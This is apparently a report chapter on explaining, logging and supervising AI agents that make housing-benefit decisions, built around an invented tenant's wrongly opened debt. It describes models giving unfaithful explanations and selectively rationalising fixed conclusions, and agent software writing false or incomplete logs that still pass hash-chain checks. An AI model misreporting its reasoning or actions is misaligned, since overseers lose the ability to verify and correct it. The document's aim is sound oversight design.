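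A lawyer would prefer the agent's reason, even though it is unfaithful, because whether a payment recurs is part of the legal test. The engineer's explanation is faithful but useless as a legal reason, since Ms K.'s entitlement does not depend on a heading in a register. An agency that received only the agent's reason might tell her that it had the law right but got a fact wrong, when the agent had not applied the legal test at all.

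The test also shows that the agent ignored regular income in 22 files because the income appeared under another heading. Appeals would not reveal this fault, because real tenants in that position would receive too much money and have no reason to complain. They might then face a large debt later.

Even 96 correct predictions do not prove what happened in Ms K.'s own file. The engineer should also rerun the original several times with only the heading changed, because a model can give different answers to identical input. The edited files must also be realistic, since the agency would learn very little from an implausible case, such as a tenant with €9 million of back pay.

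### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning a word if, and only if, it had changed their answer. The correlation between a word's influence and whether the models mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. A simpler kind of training taught the models to predict which words would influence them, but they still failed to mention those words when explaining their answers. Training on one type of influence carried over weakly or not at all to another.

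In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters, rewarding reasoning that let a second model predict the first one's answers in changed cases. The accuracy of these predictions rose by 35 points for planted hints but by only 2 for more general edits. The improvement did not extend to hints that argue against an answer. Such training is meant to make a model report that it relied on a bad hint, not to stop it from relying on one.

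A model trained to explain its behaviour might keep describing the old behaviour after an update changes it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this need not happen. They trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while keeping that behaviour from drifting far. Where old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. Without the restraint on drift, the effect disappeared.

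These results are encouraging, but the tasks were narrow. A vendor that advertises a model trained to explain itself should be able to show how the model performs on edited benefit cases. Misread back pay resembles a general edit more than a planted hint, so an agency using such a model today should probably expect something closer to the 2-point improvement.

### Which explanation governments should insist on

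The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black-box models. An explanation that simplifies such a model must be wrong in places, because if it were right everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. She recommends interpretable models, which let a person follow how the inputs lead to the result, and Busuioc also urges public bodies to prefer them.

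Interpretable models, like hand-coded rules, can become too complex for anyone to follow. Rystrøm and colleagues note that simpler models often fit the majority at the expense of unusual cases. Ms K.'s case is unusual. Also, no interpretable model can read every payslip or letter a tenant might upload.

An agency can still follow much of Rudin's advice by using the language model only to read documents. The model would enter "€525, one-off" next to the line of the payslip it relied on. Nobody would know exactly how the model read the payslip, but an official or Ms K. could check the entry at a glance. This seems the best arrangement wherever the law can be written as code.

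Others would say that governments need no causal explanation, faithful or not. A decision is lawful if the facts and the law support it, and courts seldom ask what an official was thinking. Pamuk cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who hold that the law does not require an intuitive link between the inputs and the result when an algorithm makes an administrative decision. Pamuk accepts that this may be true of existing law.

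The argument is persuasive for Ms K.'s debt. She can disprove the agency's stated reason with a payslip, whatever caused the agent's mistake. If she really had earned €1,950 every month, she would owe the money even if the agent had chosen its answer at random.

This argument is much less persuasive where the law leaves the agency a choice. Suppose an agent may waive debts in cases of hardship and does so for 30 of 100 similar tenants. Each of the other 70 receives a letter giving a lawful reason for the refusal. If the agent favoured tenants with familiar surnames, no single letter would reveal it, and each refusal might survive an appeal. To detect the bias, someone would have to change the surnames and run the cases again.

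Pamuk thinks governments should concentrate on justifying the system as a whole. She is sceptical of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for a person to get another result. Ms K., for example, would learn that she would have kept her full allowance if she had received €525 less. This is true, but she could act on it only by turning down back pay. Pamuk objects that counterfactuals steer people's choices without letting them question the system's terms. She thinks publishing technical details doesn't solve this, because it mainly empowers the experts who can interpret them.

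She wants officials to defend the system's purpose, how its developers trained it and whom it benefits or burdens. Her best example is from the United Kingdom, which cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to predict grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Explaining each student's grade separately would have hidden this pattern. The government's account of its aims, such as preventing grade inflation, let the public connect the pattern with the choices behind it. Protests followed and two senior officials resigned, even though the algorithm was lawful.

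Systems with unfair effects do need this kind of scrutiny, but a tenant with an incorrect debt cannot wait for a public debate. Pamuk herself thinks it appropriate to assess systems against existing law if they simply apply that law to individual cases. The housing agent is supposed to do only that, but it also makes policy when it decides case by case what "regular" means, and nobody has defended that policy in public. The agency must therefore give Ms K. legal reasons and defend the policy to parliament.

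### Officials also rationalise

A sceptic could reply that this holds software to a standard that people don't meet. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. The experiment's design was nearly the same as the hint test's, and people did badly. A caseworker who dislikes a tenant may likewise find a respectable reason for a refusal and sincerely believe it.

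Hase and Potts describe similar behaviour in models, which can use evidence selectively in their reasoning to reach a conclusion that seems fixed in advance. So it would be unreasonable to ban agents merely because their explanations are sometimes unfaithful. But a caseworker, unlike an agent, risks punishment if she lies to an appeals body. Any hidden prejudice she has also affects only her own cases, whereas copies of one model may repeat the same error in every office that uses it.

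An agent's explanations are easier to test than a caseworker's. A caseworker given 100 nearly identical files would notice, and by the end she would have changed her mind or grown tired. An agency can run an agent through the same files overnight, so it has little excuse for not testing the agent's explanations.

### Explanations and trust

Governments often hope that explanations will make people trust automated decisions. The public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in survey experiments published in 2023. Participants read about either a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Some learned that outsiders could inspect the algorithm, and some received an explanation of its decision. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects varied between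 the two scenarios.

These experiments measured whether an explanation makes a decision seem trustworthy. That does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful, and the participants had no way to check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* likewise found that explanations raised people's confidence, and that they measurably improved accuracy. An agency that judged its AI agent's letters by how much citizens trusted them could reward persuasive letters over accurate ones. It would do better to measure how often people who received wrong decisions spot the error after reading the letter.

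### What an agent must be able to explain

An agent that takes administrative actions should have the following capacities, some of which depend on the software around the model:

- Before an action takes effect, it states the facts and the rule that support it, in words the person affected can understand.
- It links every fact to its source. Ms K.'s letter would list the two payments separately and identify the entry in the register for each.
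- It distinguishes what it has checked from what it has assumed. If it has no evidence that the €525 recurs, it passes the case to an official and does not write that it found no sign of a one-off payment.
- It discloses everything that was in front of it when it acted, including notes and earlier suspicions that its reasons do not mention.
- It can process edited copies of a case in the same version and with the same instructions, without touching real payments or records.
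- It supplies results by group, such as tenants with back pay, so that officials can justify the system with real figures.

None of this requires the model to understand itself. Being able to rerun edited cases matters most for finding causes, because it lets the agency check the agent's explanations without having to trust the agent's own account. For Ms K., listing the two payments separately would matter more, since she would probably recognise her back pay as soon as she saw it.

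## Records that let a past action be reconstructed

Ms K. can recognise her back pay in a letter only if the agency has kept the data on the two payments as the agent received it. An engineer testing her case and an appeals body trying to find out what happened need the same data. All three depend on the log, the stored record of what an agent received, retrieved, decided and did, in order and with times.

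### What a log is

It is easy to confuse a log with other documents about the same case:

- The case file contains what the agency knows about Ms K., such as her application, her payslips and its letters to her. It would show the €630 debt but not how the agent arrived at it.
- An explanation is a text that someone composes for a particular reader, usually afterwards. The software writes a log entry when the step happens.
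- A model's written reasoning belongs in the log, but only as evidence of what the model wrote before it answered. If the reasoning includes "I checked that this payment recurs" and the log contains no matching request to the income register, the model probably never checked.

Williams and colleagues discuss traceability, the ability to track every operation in a process, which is what a log provides. They treat it as part of transparency but separate from explainability. Someone still has to turn the log into reasons that Ms K. can dispute.

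### What the log should contain

| Field | What the software should store | What the agency might not find out without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and version | A unique name for the agent, and the exact versions of its model, tools and settings | Whether an update caused the error |
| Authority | Who granted each permission, and when | Who let the agent open debts |
| Instructions | The full text in force that day | How the developer had worded "regular monthly income" |
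| Data retrieved | Exactly what each source returned at the time | Whether the register listed one payment or two |
| Rule applied | The legal provision and its version | Which income threshold the agent used |
| Tool calls and results | Every request with its values, and every response, including errors | Whether the agent looked at earlier months |
| Human approvals | Who approved what, when and on what information, or that nobody had to | Whether an official saw the back pay |
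| Messages to other agents | The full text, sender and recipient | Whether the error began elsewhere |
| Final action | The change to the payment or debt, and the letter as sent | What Ms K. was told |
| Time | The time of each entry, from one clock | What the agent knew when it acted |

The field for the agent's name is useless if several agents log in to the register with the same account. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of an access log that shows one shared account reading records 14,000 times, but not which agent read which records.

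The record must include a copy of the data as it was at the time of the decision. Suppose Ms K.'s employer corrects the register in July to list the €525 as "back pay". Anyone who looked up her income in August would see a label that was not in the data the agent used, and might blame the model for ignoring it.

An agent's own log may not be enough to show that a person approved an action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and document. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy, because the click shows only that something happened in the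 agent's interface. For a housing agency, a reliable record of approval would name Ms K. and the €630 and be stored in a system outside the agent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs that also capture an agent's rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Software can store the plans a model writes down, but it cannot record influence in the same way. The agency would still have to run the agent on edited copies of a case to find out which information affected the decision.

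### The log of Ms K.'s case

Here is an invented log for Ms K., shortened to the entries that matter. The agent handled her case early on the morning of 4 June.

| No. | Time | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 02:14:03 | Agent software | Opens the case with agent HA-2, model version 5.1 and instructions version 12 |
| 2 | 02:14:03 | Agent software | Permissions to read the register, change payments, open debts and send letters, from the head of housing allowances, 12 January |
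| 3 | 02:14:05 | Agent software | Requests Ms K.'s income for May |
| 4 | 02:14:06 | Income register | Returns two payments: €1,425, "wages", and €525, "wages" |
| 5 | 02:14:11 | Model | **Regular monthly income: €1,425 + €525 = €1,950** |
| 6 | 02:14:12 | Model | Reduction under the 2026 rule: 40% of (€1,950 − €1,425) = €210 |
| 7 | 02:14:14 | Payment system | Lowers the allowance from €620 to €410 |
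| 8 | 02:14:16 | Debt system | Opens a debt of €630 for February to April (3 × €210) |
| 9 | 02:14:16 | Agent software | No human approval required for entries 7 and 8 |
| 10 | 02:14:20 | Mail system | Sends the letter, full text attached |

Comparing entry 5 with entry 4 reveals the error. The register returned two separate payments, so the income tool had not supplied only a total. The model added the payments together without evidence that the €525 would recur. Entry 1 lets the agency check whether earlier versions of the model treated back pay differently.

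The log also shows a second error. It contains no request for Ms K.'s income for February, March or April, yet the agent opened a debt for those months, when she had no back pay.

Caputo distinguishes between outsiders' ability to understand a decision and their ability to identify who is responsible for it. Entries 3 to 6 help outsiders understand Ms K.'s decision, and entry 2 names the official who let the agent open debts.

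A real log would be much harder to read, since the text sent to the model at each step can run to many pages. An agency needs the full text for engineers and something like the table above for everyone else. Schmitz and colleagues similarly recommend tools that technical teams and subject experts can use separately, because public bodies often keep the two groups apart.

### Why running the case again is not enough

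With a hand-coded system, an auditor can enter the same data into the same program and get the same result. An AI agent may give a different result for several reasons:

- Models usually choose their words partly at random.
- Even without this randomness, a server may process a request together with different ones each time. This can change the order in which it adds numbers and hence how it rounds them, which can tip a close choice between two words.
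- The vendor may have replaced the model or changed a tool.
- The data may have changed.

Rerunning an agent may not reconstruct its decision, because a small difference early on can lead it to request other data and take a different path. According to tianpan.co, the assumption that a rerun can reconstruct a decision is "false by design" for agents. That is slightly too strong, because an agency that controls the hardware and software can make a model's output repeatable. Doing so usually slows the model, and few agencies have that much control.

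Reruns can show how often an agent makes a mistake, but only a record from 4 June can show what it did that day. Reruns can even mislead the agency. Suppose the agent misreads payments like Ms K.'s one time in ten. If an engineer runs her case ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every run comes out right, and the agency might conclude that the error never happened.

The agency therefore has to store outputs as well as inputs. It needs the complete text sent to the model at every step, the complete response, every tool result, and the versions and settings. It can then follow the original run without repeating it. If the same model version is still available, an engineer can also run it from the exact text it had just before entry 5 and see how often it makes the same mistake.

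### Hash chains

A log is ordinary data, so someone with access can edit it. A common protection is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing a single comma in the text produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of entry i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. To illustrate the principle, a toy version multiplies the previous hash by 9, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts with h(0) = 0.

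Suppose a vendor employee later edits the log so that the register seems to have returned a single payment of €1,950, which would clear the vendor's software of blame.

| Entry | Original | Hash | After the edit | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e(1): payment returned | 525 | 525 | 1,950 | 950 |
| e(2): regular income | 1,950 | 9 × 525 + 1,950 = 6,675, so 675 | 1,950 | 9 × 950 + 1,950 = 10,500, so 500 |
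| e(3): debt | 630 | 9 × 675 + 630 = 6,705, so 705 | 630 | 9 × 500 + 630 = 5,130, so 130 |

The employee changed only the first entry, but the last hash went from 705 to 130. If the old hashes are still in the log, anyone who recalculates them will find the mismatch. But an employee who can edit the entries can probably replace the hashes too, and the altered log would then look consistent. Only an outsider who had received the number 705 beforehand could tell that something had changed. An agency could send its latest hash to the national audit office every night without revealing anything about Ms K.

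*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working record-keeping system that numbers every entry, recalculates the hash chain from the start on request and reports the first break. It also provides the latest hash for storage elsewhere, because someone with enough access could otherwise rewrite the entire table unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which stores hashes on a blockchain, claims only to prove that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since.

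A hash chain does not prove that a log's entries are true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then making aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as intended, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

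### A second record

The underlying problem is that the software under review also writes the log. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software.

Logs can be wrong even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send only one, but its log omitted both the reply and the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across 365 unaltered records from five agents, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. They detected these only because they kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent software and the model.

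Comparing records with a separate ledger detects alterations more reliably than careful reading does. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, human readers flagged 37% of the altered versions by majority vote, along with 10% of the originals. The AI model that caught the most altered versions flagged 85% of them, but also 42% of the originals. In another set of records, an automatic comparison with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

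Zhao explains why better analysis of the log could not close this gap. Two agencies' agents could produce identical logs even if one opened only the debts in its log and the other opened one more and left it out. Any method that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one unless it gives no verdict. Zhao therefore recommends a second writer, a system that every important action has to pass through and that keeps its own record.

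Government agencies are well placed to do this because their payment, debt and mail systems often keep records already. The agent software wrote all ten entries in Ms K.'s log, including those that list another system as the source. The register's access log could confirm that the agent never asked about February to April, and the debt system could reveal debts that the agent's log omits. Neither could show what the model wrote in entry 5, so the agency would need a separate copy of the traffic between the agent software and the model.

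If a necessary record is lost, Zhao's method returns the verdict "undecidable" and lists what is missing. This is the right result for an auditor, who should not report a violation without evidence, but someone still has to decide whether Ms K. pays. The agency claims the money and controls the records, so she should not have to pay if it cannot produce them.

### The Horizon cases

The British Post Office scandal shows how missing records can harm people accused of wrongdoing. Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran for Post Office branches from 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the branch manager and often prosecuted. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

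Post Office branch managers could print reports of their own transactions, but these rarely showed the cause of an unexplained shortfall. Fujitsu held much more detailed audit data, a log of known errors and the tickets in which its support staff discussed faults. The Post Office could request extracts from the audit data, but its contract limited how many it could get without paying extra. Defendants depended on what the Post Office chose to request and disclose.

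Even Fujitsu's records left out important facts. Its staff could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge, though the Post Office denied this for years. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that this was possible and that the early version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". Some inserted transactions looked as if the manager had entered them. Until 2015, the logs for the most powerful support accounts showed when someone had logged in and out but not what they had done. A hash chain would only have preserved these gaps and false attributions.

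The law of evidence made matters worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Defendants therefore needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held most of it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked the court to halt the case because they had not received enough data. The court refused, and she went to prison while pregnant.

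The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

An AI agent could create similar gaps. If an engineer at the vendor unblocks a stuck case, the log should show the change under the engineer's name and not the agent's. A presumption that the system works correctly would make even less sense for agents, since they are known to make mistakes sometimes. An appeals body might still adopt one informally if it hears that the agent is right in 98% of cases and that its log has passed verification.

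### Laws, standards and guidance

Much of the current work on agent records follows *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would let people know that they are dealing with an agent and which one it is. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop problematic actions. Activity logs would record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation.

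Identifiers have since attracted the attention of standards bodies. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted in September. The IETF develops technical standards for the internet. The July version of the draft, from IETF (2026), requires tamper-evident logs with at least seven fields:

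- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource it uses
- the action it requests and whether it was authorised
- the time and a number that links related entries
- any assessment of risk that affected the authorisation
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that these fields omit the values that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent opened a debt, without the amount, €630. The draft also encourages systems to cut an agent's access when they receive a warning, which is a step towards real-time monitoring.

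In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project on agent identity. According to Biometric Update, the project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the human who delegated the authority. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments.

Far less has changed inside public bodies. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials, few of whom worked in organisations with AI-specific logging requirements. Oversight was generally well established only where the law required it.

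European law will require more of benefits systems from December 2027. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Because the article has no such list for benefits systems, a provider might argue that a log without entry 5 is good enough.

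Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, according to the text on activeMind.legal. Deployers and providers must also choose a period that suits the system's purpose, and six months is too short for a debt. If Ms K. repaid €20 a month, she would still be paying after two and a half years. An agency should keep her log at least until she has repaid the money and can no longer challenge the decision.

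Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and how to support monitoring. The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which provides common requirements and an information model. Zhao reports that both standards were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

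Many countries already have public records laws, which typically oblige agencies to preserve records of official business in any format and to destroy them only according to fixed rules. The log of a decision about someone's rent seems clearly to qualify, but an IT department could easily treat it as technical data and delete it after a few weeks. Docusign's *Agentic AI and Public Records* (2026) advises US states to protect agent logs as carefully as the primary records, set clear retention periods and plan how to redact the logs when someone requests access. This advice is sensible, although Docusign has an interest in it because it sells document management products.

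The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) for state and local governments on 19 August 2026. Its fourth principle is "Create an Accessible Audit Trail". Accessibility is a useful addition to the AI Act's requirements, since a log that only the vendor's engineers can read would leave the agency dependent on them. The playbook acknowledges that small teams may be unable to meet all its goals and asks them to document the gaps and plan how to close them. This flexibility is reasonable for a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits, but an agency should not let an agent open debts if it has no adequate audit trail.

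### Privacy, cost and unread entries

A complete log seriously intrudes on people's privacy. It duplicates information about their income, health and families, and may contain more about Ms K. than the agency needed for its decision. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends removing personal data before the software writes an entry. In Ms K.'s case, that could remove the two payments from the log, which are the evidence that the agency made a mistake.

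*aiAuthZ* offers a better compromise. It encrypts the sensitive content and calculates the chain from a hash of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. An agency that copies this design should add a long random number to each piece of content before hashing it, and later erase the number too. Otherwise someone could recover a short entry such as "€525" by hashing every plausible amount until one matched. The second record can contain much less. Zhao recommends storing only the fields needed to check a claim.

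The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping these records. If each case produced half a megabyte of text, a million cases would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Connecting the agent to old systems is likely to cost more than storage. Schmitz and colleagues note that many public services still rely partly on manual work across such systems, so designers of oversight tools cannot assume that every step will be visible.

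Agencies can also lose records they need by trying to save money on storage. AWS suggests keeping compliance logs for one to seven years but debugging logs for only 7 to 14 days. If an agency classed the model's inputs as debugging data, it might delete them before Ms K. had written her appeal.

The volume of entries is a more serious problem. At ten entries per case, 10,000 cases produce 100,000 entries, more than anyone will read. But an appeals body needs only the ten entries about Ms K., and auditors can work from samples. Software can also compare the agent's log with the payment and debt systems every night and report any mismatch. The agency must assign someone to investigate these reports. Fujitsu's staff recorded many of Horizon's faults at the time, but those records did not help the branch managers who were on trial because of the faults.

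## How supervisors and auditors can question an agent

A log is useful only if someone asks questions about it. At the housing agency, a team leader might do so on the morning after the decision about Ms K., or an auditor a year later. The team leader's job is oversight, which happens while an agent is in use and is meant to prevent or stop wrong actions. The auditor's is accountability, which comes afterwards, when someone has to explain an action to a forum that can judge it. A manager who withdraws the agent's permission to open debts is exercising oversight, and she is being held accountable when an auditor asks her why she waited until July.

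The agent opened Ms K.'s case at 02:14:03 and sent the letter 17 seconds later. Even an official on duty all night could not have read the file and intervened in that time. Only an arrangement made beforehand could have stopped the debt, such as a rule that holds every new debt until an official releases it.

### Approving everything

The simplest arrangement is for officials to approve every decision. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and each check takes three minutes. Review would then take 100 hours a day, enough to occupy 13 officials for eight hours each with almost no breaks. In three minutes, an official could read the letter and look at the register, but probably not ask an employer what a payment was for. Large caseloads are normal in this kind of work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that American government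 agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined.

Approving each step separately would be worse. In Ms K.'s case, an official would receive separate requests to lower the payment by €210, open a debt of €630 and send the letter. Each request follows from the one before, and the arithmetic is right. The mistake came earlier, when the model added two payments together. The official may never see that step, because it changes nothing outside the model's own text and so needs no permission.

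The approvals would not provide accountability either. If the appeals body asked the official why she approved the debt, she could truthfully say that the agent had proposed it and the figures added up. The log would show who approved the debt and when, but she would have no reason of her own for counting the back pay.

An agency that makes 20 decisions a day can avoid these problems by checking each case properly, and the German pilots were small enough to do this. At 2,000 decisions a day, supervisors have to choose which cases to examine.

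### Choosing which cases to check

A random sample is the usual choice. If an error affects a share p of all cases, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one example is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 299 cases has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹) of including at least one affected case. Checking the sample takes 15 hours, which an agency could spread over a month.

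Ms K.'s problem is rarer. Suppose that back pay occurs in 1% of cases and the agent gets 20% of those wrong. The error then affects only 0.2% of all cases, and the same sample has about a 45% chance of including an affected case. If a supervisor could select only cases with back pay, checking 14 would be enough.

| Sample | Share of these cases with the error | Chance of at least one | Review time |
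| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 random cases, common error | 1% | 95.0% | 15 hours |
| 299 random cases, back-pay error | 0.2% | 45.0% | 15 hours |
| 1,497 random cases, back-pay error | 0.2% | 95.0% | 75 hours |
| 14 back-pay cases | 20% | 95.6% | 42 minutes |

Supervisors therefore need to be able to select cases by type, and they need to search the source data to do it. For back pay, for example, they could look for people with two payments from one employer in the same month, or with an income well above that of the month before. A search for cases the agent had labelled as back pay would miss those it had not recognised, like Ms K.'s.

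Supervisors still need random samples, because they can only select the types of case they have thought of. Finding no errors in a few cases is also weak evidence that errors are rare. If all 14 back-pay cases are correct, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 20%, but it could easily be 10%. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, she would need 59 cases without an error.

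Some systems themselves choose which cases officials review, sending them only the outputs with low confidence scores. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. It tested such a routing procedure on one task with one model, and cautions that the scores were not a validated measure of confidence in the final answer. An agent that always treats wages as regular income might give its output on Ms K. a high confidence score, and her case would then never reach an official.

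### What reviewers notice

The figures so far hold only if a reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she overlooks half of them, her chance of catching at least one error across 14 back-pay cases falls from about 95% to 77%. Psychologists have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength among officials is less clear than many critics of automation assume.

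Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on this in 2023, all conducted in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers' performance after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this but also found what they call selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

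The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may not last. The experiments compare an algorithm with an expert, so they don't rule out that people trust both too much.

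*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference to their trust. Officials who judge recommendations this way could correct an error that struck them as odd, but they would be much less likely to catch one that fitted their expectations, such as a wrong conclusion that a tenant on benefits has failed to report income.

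Newer studies of hiring and lending are more discouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants were equally likely to follow either. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). In a University of Washington experiment, people chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom had equal credentials. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that the researchers simulated the AI advice to control how biased it was. Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that when the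 advice favoured one group, participants followed it up to 90% of the time. Since the four candidates were equally qualified, no single choice among them was a mistake, and a supervisor could have seen the bias only by comparing many decisions.

The effort a correction takes seems to strongly affect whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from suggestions they believed came from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An official who reviews Ms K.'s debt faces the same kind of choice, because she can approve it with one click but has to reopen the file and find a payslip to reject it.

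People also pay more attention to some outputs than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and concentrated on extreme ones. That may be a sensible use of their time, but Ms K's €210 cut looks quite ordinary, so reviewers with the same habit would pass over it.

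AI can still help officials do better work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports on a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which a chatbot improved the accuracy of benefits caseworkers by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Those caseworkers used the chatbot to help answer a client's question, whereas someone who approves an agent's decisions starts from a finished result and has to find a reason to doubt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the standard models of human oversight assume a classifier that hands its output to a person. There is much less evidence about people who supervise agents, and an agency should be reluctant to assume that they do better than people who check a classifier's output.

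A housing agency could test whether its officials catch the agent's mistakes by mixing in invented cases in which the agent has misread back pay. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images to test whether screeners are paying attention. If officials approve 6 out of 10 of the invented cases, their approval is a poor safeguard.

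### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

Many laws require human oversight without asking for such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, on the assumption that a person will catch the errors, and they shift the blame for missed errors from agencies and vendors to the operators.

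Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. This process could delay useful systems while slow and inaccurate manual procedures continue, which would especially affect tenants who wait months for a decision. But a test with planted errors takes days, and an agency that has never run one doesn't know whether its safeguard works. A bigger difficulty is that approval before adoption covers only the agent as it was then, so the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

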